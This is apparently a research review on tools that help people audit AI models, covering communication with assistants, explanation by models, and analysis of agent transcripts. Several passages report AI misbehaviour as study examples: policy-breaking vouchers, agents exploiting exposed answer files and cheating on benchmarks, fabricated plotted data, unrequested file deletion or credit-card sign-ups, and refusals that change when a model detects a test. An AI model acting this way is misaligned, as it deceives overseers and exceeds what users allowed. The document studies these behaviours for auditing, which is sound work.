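| "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| "My best friend got married, but the day was miserable" | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "I got the job, but the office burned down" | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "I wasn't invited" | Pass | Fail | Pass |

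More sentences like the first would add failures without helping to choose between the explanations. The third sentence is the best test of whether the turn from happy to sad explains the failures, because only that explanation predicts a failure there. In Bayesian terms, the grid is a rough way to find results whose weight is far from 1.

According to Pirolli, Heuer's method is meant to help analysts generate more hypotheses, divide their attention more evenly among them, focus on evidence that distinguishes between them, and reduce confirmation bias. Trials have supported only some of these claims. People who used the method on paper distorted evidence less but still showed confirmation bias.

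People who used the software, by contrast, considered no more evidence and generated no more hypotheses than people who did the method by hand. This suggests that putting the grid on a screen adds little, but it doesn't show that the method is useless, because both groups used it. The version for teams was meant to counter face-to-face groups' tendency to focus on evidence and hypotheses that members already share, but even teams whose members started with different views showed no less confirmation bias than people working alone.

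Those tools left the thinking to the analyst, but a language model could help fill in the grid by proposing rival explanations and writing sentences for which they predict different outputs. In the 2026 experiment, a model guessed the causes of odd AI behaviours, and its first three guesses often included the cause that investigators had found. This suggests that a model could supply useful rivals. They don't all have to be good, since the target model's outputs will rule many of them out. But an assistant model that tends to agree with its user may offer only weak rivals to the explanation the analyst favours, so it makes sense to ask for explanations before revealing that preference.

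### Whether to commit early

Researchers disagree about whether people should settle on an explanation early. In a review of confirmation bias quoted in Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson suggested that knowing about the bias might make people more cautious about making up their minds quickly. *The role of actively open-minded thinking* (2013) offers some support for such caution. People who scored higher on this trait collected more information before making an estimate, and those who collected more were more accurate. The finding is a correlation, and it applies where more information helps.

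Klein and his colleagues, who developed the data-frame theory, argue that experts do better by committing to an explanation early and watching for signs that it is wrong. One of their cases, which Commoncog recounts, is a nurse caring for a premature baby who had been doing well. The nurse had a firm expectation of how this baby behaved, so she noticed when the baby was limp in her mother's arms, although the monitors showed nothing unusual. Over the next few hours, the baby's skin turned grey, food stayed in her stomach and her breathing stopped more often. By gathering this evidence for a second explanation, the nurse was also testing the first. She knew that something was seriously wrong before laboratory tests confirmed an infection.

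Commoncog reports that people who kept an open mind did worse than the experts in nearly every natural setting Klein's group examined. It says a single expert who succeeded by keeping an open mind would refute this part of the theory. But it also advises anyone who finds such an expert to check whether someone else performs better, which makes counterexamples easy to dismiss.

Klein also objects to the way researchers identify bias. Collins, in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*, quotes his discussion of the *Vincennes*, the US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew mistook it for a fighter. Of 150 earlier challenges to aircraft in the region, 83% were to Iranian military planes and 1.3% to commercial ones. Klein argues that if the crew had held fire and a fighter had attacked, researchers would have accused them of ignoring those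 figures, so the bias explanation "explains too much". His argument is a fair warning against judging an auditor's reasoning by how the audit turned out. It is a weaker objection to the criticism of the request for sentences biased against Mormons, because anyone could see before running those sentences that they would provide little evidence about the hypothesis.

Klein's own company tested whether experts are slower to settle on an explanation. Sieck and colleagues gave sixty people the scenario about the Afghan governor seen with adversaries of the United States. People with field experience considered an average of 1.41 explanations, compared with 1.15 for laypeople and 0.78 for trained novices. Of those with field experience, 59% said that they should suspend judgment, as did 57% of novices and 30% of laypeople. This fits the advice to hold off. But people with field experience also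 had higher initial confidence than laypeople, averaging 71 versus 53 on a 100-point scale. Sieck and colleagues call the evidence on whether experts fixate less "quite mixed".

The difference was clearer in how people responded to a surprising fact. In another scenario, Serbian students in Kosovo largely stopped taking a bus to college after US forces reduced its armed escort. Five of the 17 people with field experience asked why the students had stopped, compared with three of the other 43. But only three of the 60 suggested the right answer, that the students' mothers wouldn't let them go.

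Sieck and colleagues link this to an experiment by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, in which people tried to discover how genes control other genes. Everyone started with the same wrong hypothesis and could run simulated experiments. Those who kept looking for support never found the right mechanism, while those who tried to explain the results that didn't fit usually did. Dunbar later saw very experienced scientists make the opposite mistake by discarding good data that supported their hypotheses.

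Research on medical diagnosis also suggests that when people form a hypothesis matters less than whether they follow through on it. Sprafka gave thirty medical students three simulated cases, telling some to form hypotheses early and others to wait, and giving the rest no instruction. The instructions had no detectable effect on outcomes, though the groups were too small to reveal a modest one. On one case, the less accurate students had either never thought of the right diagnosis or thought of it and dropped it.

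Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, describe a study of 39 trainee anaesthetists in a simulated emergency. The patient's oxygen was falling because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube. Rudolph sorted the trainees into four groups according to how they approached the problem:

| | Stalled | Fixated on one diagnosis | Jumped between diagnoses | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
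| Trainees | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Average number of diagnoses considered | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Average treatment steps for a diagnosis | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Trainees who solved the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The trainees who jumped between diagnoses considered the most possibilities, but they didn't test any of them enough to rule it out. The adaptive trainees considered nearly as many and tested them further. The study doesn't prove that persistence caused their success, since some may have continued because the treatment was working. Still, the findings are hard to reconcile with advice simply to consider more options.

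Morrison and colleagues also modeled mathematically how fixation develops. In their model, as a diagnosis becomes more plausible, the person gives less weight to new signs, so contrary signs weaken it less and it becomes more plausible still. An auditor can limit this effect by deciding in advance what would count as a contrary result, such as "If fewer than three of the next ten sentences fail, I'll drop this".

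The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Farnam Street's *Streetlights and Shadows*, a summary of Klein's 2009 book, gives his advice as "Speculate, but test your speculations instead of committing to them." Forming a hypothesis early is also less risky in an audit than in an operating room, because most tests take seconds and no patient gets worse during them. But newcomers to auditing lack the detailed expectations that helped the nurse notice something wrong, so they may need more help from the tool.

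One such aid that Klein's group recommends, according to Commoncog, is to keep track of the few facts an explanation rests on and the facts the analyst considered but set aside. An auditing tool could keep the wedding sentence pinned beside the hypothesis it inspired, along with any puzzling passes. If a later test contradicts the hypothesis, the auditor can return to those sentences and look for another explanation that fits them.

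## How a person and an AI assistant communicate

An auditor who needs neutral sentences about Mormons has to make that clear to the assistant model and then check that the sentences it returns are neutral. Rastogi and colleagues made supporting this exchange their second goal for AdaTest++. Research on conversation between people helps explain why such exchanges go wrong, and research on earlier software assistants covers when a program should act on its own initiative.

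### How people check that they understand each other

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares conversation to a duet because both sides have to coordinate. They rely on common ground, which is what both know and know they share. Adding to it is called grounding. Understanding is never perfect, so people aim to meet a grounding criterion, which is that both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose.

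In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan hadn't succeeded in asking his question until Barbara had cleared up what he meant. They divide each contribution into a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of understanding it.

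People look for positive evidence that they have been understood and don't just assume it from silence. A listener can nod or say "uh huh", keep paying attention, or give a reply that fits. For an assistant model, a fitting reply is the most useful of these. Suppose an auditor shows it the sentence about the friend's wedding and asks for more like it. If it returns nine sentences about weddings, the auditor can see what it took "like" to mean. The auditor would learn almost nothing if it only replied "Understood". *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) warns that apparent acceptance can hide a misunderstanding. Language models may be especially prone to this. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites a finding that they do less grounding than people and tend to presume common ground instead of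 building it.

Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to minimize their combined effort. A rough request followed by a correction often takes less work than a perfect request, so speakers start with a rough one and let the listener help. They break up difficult information and check each part. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator over 70% of the time. An assistant model could similarly write five sentences for approval before writing fifty.

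The effort each technique takes depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect this effort, and the last column of the table shows how they apply to a typical text chat with an assistant model.

| Property | Meaning | Text chat with an assistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | The parties share the same surroundings | No, though both may have access to the same tests |
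| Visibility | They can see each other | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | No |
| Cotemporality | Messages arrive at about the time the sender produces them | Roughly |
| Simultaneity | Both can send at once | Usually not |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Yes |
| Reviewability | The receiver can reread messages | Yes |
| Revisability | The sender can edit a message privately before sending it | Yes |

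Showing someone which object you mean takes much more effort in a text box than face to face, where you can just point. A tool can make this easy again by letting the auditor click on the sentences they mean. Chatting also takes more effort for the auditor than for the model. The auditor has to word the request, type it and read the reply, while the model can easily write fifty sentences. Since the auditor's time is scarce, a tool should save it even if the model has to do more work.

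This theory describes people, so it doesn't show that a language model understands in the same way. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) uses "common ground" more narrowly, to mean practical agreement about matters such as the goal and the current state of the work. Researchers can observe this kind of agreement. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) assesses it by counting how often the partners in a puzzle task ask for clarification, repair a misunderstanding or accept a description.

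### When a system should act unasked

An assistant model that waits for instructions leaves the auditor to initiate everything, but one that acts on every idea it generates will interrupt constantly. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for deciding between acting and waiting. Its example is LookOut, which read the email a user had just opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

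There are four possible outcomes, because the system either acts or holds back, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. Let *a*₁ be the value of acting when the user wants it and *a*₀ its value when the user doesn't. Let *h*₁ and *h*₀ be the values of holding back in the same two cases. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected values are:

Acting: *p* · *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *a*₀

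Holding back: *p* · *h*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *h*₀

The system should act when acting has the higher expected value. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p*(threshold) = (*h*₀ − *a*₀) / [(*h*₀ − *a*₀) + (*a*₁ − *h*₁)]

The user loses *h*₀ − *a*₀ if the system acts when it should have held back, and *a*₁ − *h*₁ if it holds back when it should have acted. The more harm an unwanted action does compared with a missed one, the surer the system needs to be before it acts.

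Here is an example with invented numbers. An assistant model finds twelve sentences about money in an auditor's "other" folder and could move them to a new folder. Moving them is worth 1 if the auditor wants this and 0 if not. Leaving them is worth 0.4 if the auditor wants them moved and 0.9 if not. The model should move the sentences only if it is more than 60% sure that the auditor wants this, because the two options have equal expected value at a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

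The threshold changes with the situation. If the auditor is in a hurry, and leaving sentences in place when the auditor wanted them moved is worth only 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.5. An undo button that raises the value of an unwanted move from 0 to 0.3 has the same effect. An assistant model can therefore take more initiative when its mistakes are easy to reverse.

The system can also ask the auditor. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 if the auditor wants the sentences moved and 0.7 if they don't. Asking is then the best option when the probability that they want the sentences moved is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range the system should do nothing, and above it the system should move the sentences. If a question were disruptive enough to reduce those values to 0.5 and 0.4, asking would never be the best option.

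When LookOut could not identify a day for a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user choose. This follows another of Horvitz's principles, that an uncertain system should do less but do it correctly. An assistant model unsure how to divide a folder could likewise highlight the twelve sentences and leave them in place.

The rule is harder to apply to an audit than to email. LookOut estimated the probability of a single goal, and Horvitz's team trained it on about 1,000 messages sorted by whether they concerned scheduling. An auditor has many possible goals, which change during the work, and a tool is unlikely to have labelled examples of them. Horvitz offers a simpler option, which is to let users set the thresholds at which the system asks or acts.

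*From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) supports the general idea that timing matters, though it didn't test Horvitz's formula. In the study, people worked with agents that carried out physical tasks. Agents that never communicated needed many more steps because they lacked information, and agents that always communicated added steps by interrupting the work. Agents that chose when to communicate finished more efficiently.

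### Twelve questions

In 2019 Saleema Amershi and colleagues published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, which became a common reference for designers. Five years later, Bansal, Amershi, Horvitz and others revisited the subject because AI agents could now browse the web, run code and spend money. They list twelve challenges, each worded as a question. The table illustrates each one with an example from an audit.

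| Challenge | In an audit |
|---|---|
| **From user to agent** | |
| What should the agent achieve? | "Find bias" could mean finding hostile answers or finding unequal ones |
| What preferences should it respect? | The auditor wants no real people's names in the tests |
| What should it do differently next time? | It should use fewer weddings |
| **From agent to user** | |
| What can it do? | It can write tests but may be unable to run the target model |
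| What is it about to do? | It plans to re-sort 2,000 outputs |
| What is it doing now? | It is still running tests, or it has stopped at an error |
| Were there side effects? | It overwrote the auditor's earlier labels |
| Was the goal achieved? | The fifty sentences may or may not be neutral |
| **In both directions** | |
| How can the user verify its behaviour? | Each summary links to the outputs behind it |
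| How can it behave consistently? | The same request produces questions one day and statements the next |
| How much detail is appropriate? | A report could have one line per folder or one per test |
| Which past interactions should it consider? | Last week the auditor defined "neutral" |

Bansal and colleagues drew the list from earlier research and their experience building agents, and most of their examples are hypothetical. The list is useful as a checklist for designers, but it doesn't show which problems occur most often or do the most damage.

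At least some of these problems occur in practice. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent of this kind. They generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, but the agents' abilities didn't match what they expected. The agents also produced an overwhelming amount of communication and relied on users' trust before giving them any reason for it.

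### Turning a hunch into a request

Clark and Brennan's account of the effort communication takes suggests one reason why the AdaTest++ participant couldn't phrase the request for neutral sentences about Mormons. Unfamiliar things take more effort to describe than familiar ones. A hunch about a model's behaviour is usually unfamiliar, and the auditor may not have a name for it yet. The auditor also doesn't know which words will most affect the assistant model's output, and may change their criteria after seeing the outputs.

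Even a request that seems clear can fail. Bansal and colleagues asked two chatbots for recent papers that cited a particular paper. One returned links to the paper itself, and the other found only two of the few hundred citing papers. Formal languages for stating goals avoid the ambiguity of such requests, but they are harder to use and can express less.

An auditor can give examples of a feature instead of describing it. The wedding sentence alone is ambiguous, but a second example that shares only the important feature, such as "I got the job, but the office burned down", helps show that the auditor means the turn from happy to sad.

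Templates such as those in AdaTest++ supply most of the wording of a request and show newcomers what they can ask for. They help most when a user's hunch fits a pattern the designers anticipated.

An editable plan shows the user how the assistant model interprets a request before the model acts on it. Bansal and colleagues mention GitHub's Copilot Workspace, a programming tool that presents a plan for the user's approval. In an audit, the plan might be to write forty hostile sentences about Mormons and count how many are labeled negative. An auditor who reads the plan before the tests run can see that it lacks neutral sentences and a comparison group, and add them. Noticing a gap in someone else's plan is often easier than writing a complete request, though a long plan takes time to read.

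The assistant model can also ask clarifying questions. Without them, an agent may guess what the user wants. *Morae* (2025) presents a system, developed through research with blind and low-vision people, that pauses an agent so that users can make choices. In its field study, agents frequently went ahead when the user's preference was unclear.

But questions have a drawback that Horvitz's calculation could easily miss. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant. Half received an answer straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. In two of each person's three decisions, the assistant's answer broke a stated requirement. In one task, the user needed a smart lock within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they would install it themselves. An answer could follow this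 preference and still miss the deadline.

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more answers unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept errors in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about than in other parts. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust would not have detected the change in their behavior.

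The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because the assistant also tailored its answers to the replies. People may have accepted more answers partly because the tailored ones suited them better. Participants could still have found the errors by comparing each answer with the requirements, but such errors are easy to miss in any case. In a pilot study, only six of 21 people identified a broken requirement.

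The same thing could plausibly happen in an audit, though none of these decisions was one. An assistant model might offer the auditor a choice between short and long sentences, then return short ones. Pleased with the result, the auditor might not notice that half the sentences are hostile. A tool could reduce this risk by listing the original requirements next to the results and marking which requirements a separate check has confirmed.

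Corrections can also introduce errors. Bansal and colleagues describe a programmer who asks an agent to fix how its code handles names with special characters. The agent fixes this but stops sorting the orders by date, even though the programmer wanted them sorted. Similarly, an assistant model told to use fewer weddings might also drop the turn from happy to sad. The assistant should therefore recheck earlier requirements after every correction.

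### What the assistant model needs to convey

A general description of an agent's abilities can mislead people. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to plot features from a public dataset about leaves. It could browse the web, but the tool it used to run code had no internet access, so it made up data and plotted that. A user who knew only that ChatGPT could browse would have expected real data. They also needed to know when it could browse. Long documents, such as the one of over 60 pages that OpenAI published for GPT-4, don't solve this problem. An auditing tool could instead label each output with its source, so that users don't mistake a response the assistant model made up for one from the target model.

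An agent should ask permission before taking steps that are expensive, irreversible or likely to go against the user's wishes. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that deletes old files, including project documents its user still needs. But they also describe an agent that reports every small change to a user's social media posts. Among dozens of notifications, the user misses the one saying that a post will now coincide with a sensitive event.

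An agent can avoid this by describing the most informative parts of its plan first. In a study in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people guessed a warehouse robot's goal from its description of what it would do. When the robot described the most informative actions first, people chose the right goal 85% of the time after hearing 20% of the plan (about two of nine actions, on average). The scenarios were very simple, so people would probably need to hear more of a complex plan. For an assistant model, "I'll leave out sentences with negation" may be more informative than "I'll write fifty sentences", because the auditor learns from it which explanation the tests can't check.

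While an agent works, people need to know whether it is making progress. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) reports that many participants lost track of whether the agent was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them. Many also missed quick actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, even when watching closely. *Sidekick* (2026) suggests that as agents become faster and more accurate, users may need less help finding errors and more help with issues such as preferences and privacy.

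Afterwards, the agent should report side effects. An agent that books a flight might also sign the user up for a credit card to get a discount, which the user couldn't tell from the booking alone. The user also has to judge whether the agent achieved the goal. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a 100-page research survey. Citations help the user check what the survey includes, but if an author is missing, the user needs to know where the agent searched. Similarly, someone who reads that an audit found no failures needs to know where the audit looked.

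Uncertainty affects most of the twelve challenges, though it isn't listed as one of them. An assistant model can ask the auditor if it is unsure what they want, but only more tests can settle whether its finding about the target model is right. Bansal and colleagues mention an early system that used gradually changing colours to show how sure it was that it had understood the user. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which people relied less on an AI's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. This helps only if the AI expresses more uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong.

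A person and an assistant also need to keep their agreements from one session to the next. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* examines whether common ground is preserved when an agent compresses a conversation into stored memory and retrieves it in a later session. Suppose an auditor and an assistant model agree that "neutral" sentences contain no praise. A stored note that the auditor studies religious bias would be accurate but omit this definition, and the next batch of tests might use a different one.

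### Telling people where an AI fails

Once developers learn from an audit where a model tends to fail, they can tell the people who use it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such statements behaviour descriptions, such as "our system often describes mountain climbing as skiing". They recommend that descriptions be simple, cover only common or serious behaviours, and help people decide what to do.

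They tested the idea with 225 online workers and three tasks, which were spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with behaviour descriptions. Everyone judged 30 items. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers with a fixed number of errors:

| Items | Correct AI answers | Description shown to the third group |
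|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary items | 19 | None |
| 5 from one weak area | 2 | The AI's accuracy or typical confusion for such items |
| 5 from a second weak area | 1 | The same |

In the review task, the weak areas were reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. The researchers told everyone who saw the AI's answers that the AI was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 22 of these 30 items (73%).

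On reviews and birds, people given the AI's answers and descriptions were more accurate than people working alone (95% confidence intervals for the gain, 6 to 22 percentage points for reviews and 0 to 16 for birds). The difference was not significant for satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with descriptions than with the AI's answers alone on any of the tasks, so the overall results don't show that the descriptions themselves helped.

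The clearest evidence that the descriptions help comes from the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, so the AI had misled them. People who also saw the descriptions did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. They could act on the warning in the descriptions because they could tell the woodpeckers apart themselves.

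In the review task, the descriptions made no significant difference in the weak areas. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to do with the warning. The best response was to reverse the AI's answer. A review is either real or fake, so if an AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answers in both weak areas would have scored 26 out of 30. Telling people "For reviews like this, the opposite answer is usually right" might have worked better than giving them an accuracy figure.

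Cabrera and colleagues also argue that descriptions led people to rely more on the AI for ordinary items, because its errors seemed confined to known areas. The evidence for this is weak. On these items, both groups with AI help did better than people working alone, but the paper reports no significant difference between the group with descriptions and the group without them. People with descriptions became more accurate on reviews and birds over the session, which suggests that they learned to use the descriptions, though this analysis was exploratory.

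The descriptions didn't change how helpful or trustworthy people found the AI. As in the experiment on clarifying questions, people's opinion of an assistant didn't reliably indicate how well they used it.

### Asking a model to explain itself

Developers write behaviour descriptions in advance, and every user sees the same ones. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model itself teach people how it behaves. In this approach, called agentic interpretability, the model talks with the user over several turns, works out what they know and misunderstand, and uses this to help them form a better mental model of how it behaves. It also takes the initiative, as a good teacher does. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers study the model's internals directly, for example by translating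 its internal activity into text.

Earlier research extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any person, and taught them to grandmasters. In one example, Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It would find out what a player already understands, introduce a concept slightly beyond that, set puzzles and answer questions. An auditor might use a chatbot in a similar way to learn when the chatbot refuses requests.

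They also suggest how to measure whether such teaching works. The person predicts what the model will do with new inputs, for instance whether it will refuse, and researchers compare the predictions with the model's behaviour. If the predictions are more accurate after the conversation than before, the person has learned something about the model. If researchers can't look up the right answers, they can check whether the person does better at a practical task, such as winning chess games.

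The proposal is an argument for a line of research, and its examples are hypothetical. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as a useful complement to other methods but raises two main objections.

A model's fluent explanation may be false. Zhu and colleagues point out that the reasons a model gives may not reflect the computations that produced its answer, and that models also invent facts. Kim and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this, writing that "Models do not know why they behave as they do." They compare models to native speakers who form correct sentences but can't explain the grammar. They suggest that the person and the model can work out the explanation together. The person proposes new inputs, the model shows what it would do, and both learn from the result.

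This is a good answer if the conversation includes real tests. The person can then treat the model's account of itself as a hypothesis about its behaviour, which can be useful even if it is wrong about the mechanism, as long as it predicts what the model does. If the model only describes how it would respond, the person is checking one statement against another. An auditor should therefore run the suggested inputs in a separate session that doesn't contain the model's predictions.

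A deceptive model would be a more serious problem. Kim and colleagues reply that the most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception in 2025, and that people should use this period to learn from them. They say inspective methods may suit high-stakes work better, such as looking for hidden goals. They also propose combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery", in which researchers alter a model's internals while it explains what is changing. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with what the researchers can see. Kim and colleagues report no experiment showing that this would expose a deceptive model.

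The other objection is that the explanation depends on the questions the person asks. Two auditors may come away with different accounts of the same model, and researchers can't easily repeat the conversation or tell which part of it made a difference. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this too, and suggest that the model write a report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, so that others can check and criticize it. For evaluation, they suggest replacing some of the human users with language models, which would make it practical to run many more conversations.

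A report lets readers criticize one conversation, but it can't show that a second conversation would have led to the same conclusion. Researchers could help check this by running a hundred conversations with simulated users who start with different beliefs about the model, then seeing whether the reports agree. Agreement would still not prove the account true, since the same model gave all the explanations.

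The model's picture of the user may also change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways, a risk Kim and colleagues mention only briefly. For instance, if a model infers that an auditor suspects negation, it may offer explanations about negation because they fit that suspicion. An auditor can check for this by asking for an explanation in several new conversations, stating no suspicion in one and a different suspicion in each of the others.

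## Reading large numbers of agent transcripts

AdaTest++ and similar auditing tools help people produce new evidence about a model. People who evaluate AI agents often already have more evidence than they can read, because the software that runs an agent records what it does.

### What a transcript contains

A transcript is the full record of an AI system's run. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), such records can include the agent's instructions, replies, reasoning text and tool calls, as well as whatever each tool returned. They often also include metadata, such as timestamps, error codes and a task score.

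An agent repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, receives the result and decides what to do next. Each round adds text to the transcript. A 2026 chart from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, plots single runs on axes that extend to 1,250 steps and 800,000 output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need ten hours to read a transcript of 200,000 tokens. If an agent attempts each of a benchmark's 100 tasks ten times, it produces 1,000 transcripts.

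The share of tasks the agent solved can't replace reading the transcripts. An agent may fail because nobody installed a program it needed, or succeed because the benchmark's designers left the answer in a file by mistake.

### Finding out why an agent got stuck

Transluce built Docent to help people find such problems. It summarizes, searches and clusters transcripts (Meng, Huang and colleagues, *Introducing Docent*, 2025).

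A summary lists the main steps of a run, along with any mistakes, progress and odd behaviour. Clicking on an item opens that part of the transcript, so the user can check the summary against it.

To search, the user describes a pattern in plain language, and a language model checks every transcript for it. In simulated airline customer service conversations, a search found two cases in which Anthropic's model Claude gave a customer a $100 voucher against the airline's policy. In one of them, Claude offered it as condolence for the death of the customer's wife. Searches can also be open-ended. When the team asked whether an agent had ever done anything completely irrelevant to its task, Docent found ten examples of GPT-4o getting stuck and producing gibberish, including a passage about "chestnut facts".

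Docent can group the results of a search into clusters. It first writes a short description of how each transcript matches the search. A large language model proposes categories for these descriptions, and a smaller model assigns each description to one. Docent then adjusts the categories so that they overlap as little as possible and cover all the descriptions. Because the user chooses the search, the same transcripts can be clustered by reason for failure or by missing program.

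Meng and colleagues used both kinds of cluster on InterCode, a set of beginner-level hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o attempted 79 exercises five times each and solved 68.6%. The team first clustered the reasons GPT-4o got stuck and noticed that many involved missing tools. They then clustered the tools it had tried to use, installed 14 software packages and ran the exercises again, and the solve rate rose to 78%.

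Meng and colleagues attribute the gain to the packages, but they also turned on network access, which at least one exercise required, so it is unclear how much the packages contributed on their own. The gain does show that the original score partly measured a faulty set-up. The team also found by hand that four of the 11 exercises GPT-4o still never solved were broken. The task in one was to name the owner of an internet address that had changed hands since the exercise was written.

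### Rerunning an agent from an altered checkpoint

Docent can also save the state of the agent's computer during a run. A user can return to a saved point, change a message or a tool's output, and let the agent continue from there. Like editing one word in a test sentence, this lets people test the explanations that a search suggests.

In one example from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, Claude refused to plagiarize a short story after an error message showed it a file path containing the words "benchmark/harmful_tools". Meng and colleagues suspected that the path had revealed to Claude that it was being tested. They shortened the path to "tools" and reran the agent, which no longer refused. In another case, an agent had solved a hacking exercise by reading the answer in an exposed file. After the team removed the answer from the tool's output, the agent failed all ten attempts.

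Agents vary from run to run, so one changed outcome is weak evidence. A user should also rerun the unaltered version several times, because the agent might have stopped refusing without the change. Ten failures in ten runs are stronger evidence, but at 95% confidence they are still compatible with the agent solving the exercise legitimately up to about 26% of the time.

Hints can make it hard to tell how close an agent came to succeeding on its own. The team got GPT-4o to solve five more InterCode exercises by intervening. In one exercise, they told the agent to look at a file named "hidden", which it had found and ignored. In another, they searched the web for where the answer was likely to be and told the agent. The agent seems to have nearly succeeded in the first exercise, but in the second it may not have had the knowledge that the team supplied.

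### Turning "sycophancy" into a rubric

To count how often a behaviour occurs, a user needs a definition that a language model can apply to every transcript. People struggle to agree on such a definition, as Schwettmann noted of sycophancy. Transluce's *Rubric Refinement* says that language models apply rubrics literally and inconsistently, and often fixate on a phrase in a way the rubric's writer didn't intend.

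In Docent, an assistant model helps the user write the rubric. The user roughly describes the behaviour they want to find. The assistant reads a sample of transcripts, drafts a rubric, and asks about unclear cases. The user replies in a chat or marks where the rubric gave the wrong result, and the assistant rewrites the rubric. When the user is satisfied, Docent applies the rubric to the whole collection and counts the matches.

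Suppose the first draft of a rubric treats the phrase "You're absolutely right" as a sign of sycophancy. It will flag replies to users who are right. After the evaluator marks one of these as an error, the assistant might limit the rubric to agreement with false claims. The next sample might contain a reply that praises a bad business plan and then lists its problems. The evaluator now has to decide whether the praise counts as sycophancy, a question they might not have considered before seeing the reply. The process uses this change in the evaluator's criteria, called criteria drift, to refine the rubric.

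Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use Docent. A coding agent, which writes and runs programs on request, now drafts the instructions for the judging model, and the user reviews them. This is faster, but users may have to find the unclear cases on their own.

### Recording how an analysis reached its conclusion

A coding agent can also make mistakes that its final report doesn't reveal. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) mentions misread data, unjustified assumptions and examples picked to fit a misleading story. A full log of the agent's actions is little help, because the people checking the analysis would have another long transcript to read, with the important decisions buried in hundreds of lines.

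Transluce's solution, released in June 2026, is a format called an Analysis Plan. It divides an analysis into query steps, which filter, group or count records, and reading steps, in which a language model judges or summarizes them. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives this example:

1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A reading step summarizes the agent's mistakes in each one, using 100 separate calls to a language model.
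3. A query collects the summaries into a single list.
4. A reading step sorts the list into five to ten categories.

A web page shows the query or instructions for each step, along with the results. In a demonstration on SWE-rebench, a programming benchmark, a query selected 200 runs in which the agent had solved its task. In a reading step, GPT-5.5 then checked each run for signs of cheating. Transluce reports finding instances of cheating in about 15 minutes.

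Other people can rerun a plan, but unchanged steps reuse their stored results, so identical answers may not show that the model would judge the transcripts the same way twice. To test that, someone has to force the model to read them again. Tracing a claim to its evidence can also mean following several citations, because a reading step can cite only the material it received. In the example above, the categories cite summaries, and a reader has to open those summaries to reach the transcripts. Users can also let reading steps run without approval, so a plan might produce a report before anyone looks at the plan.

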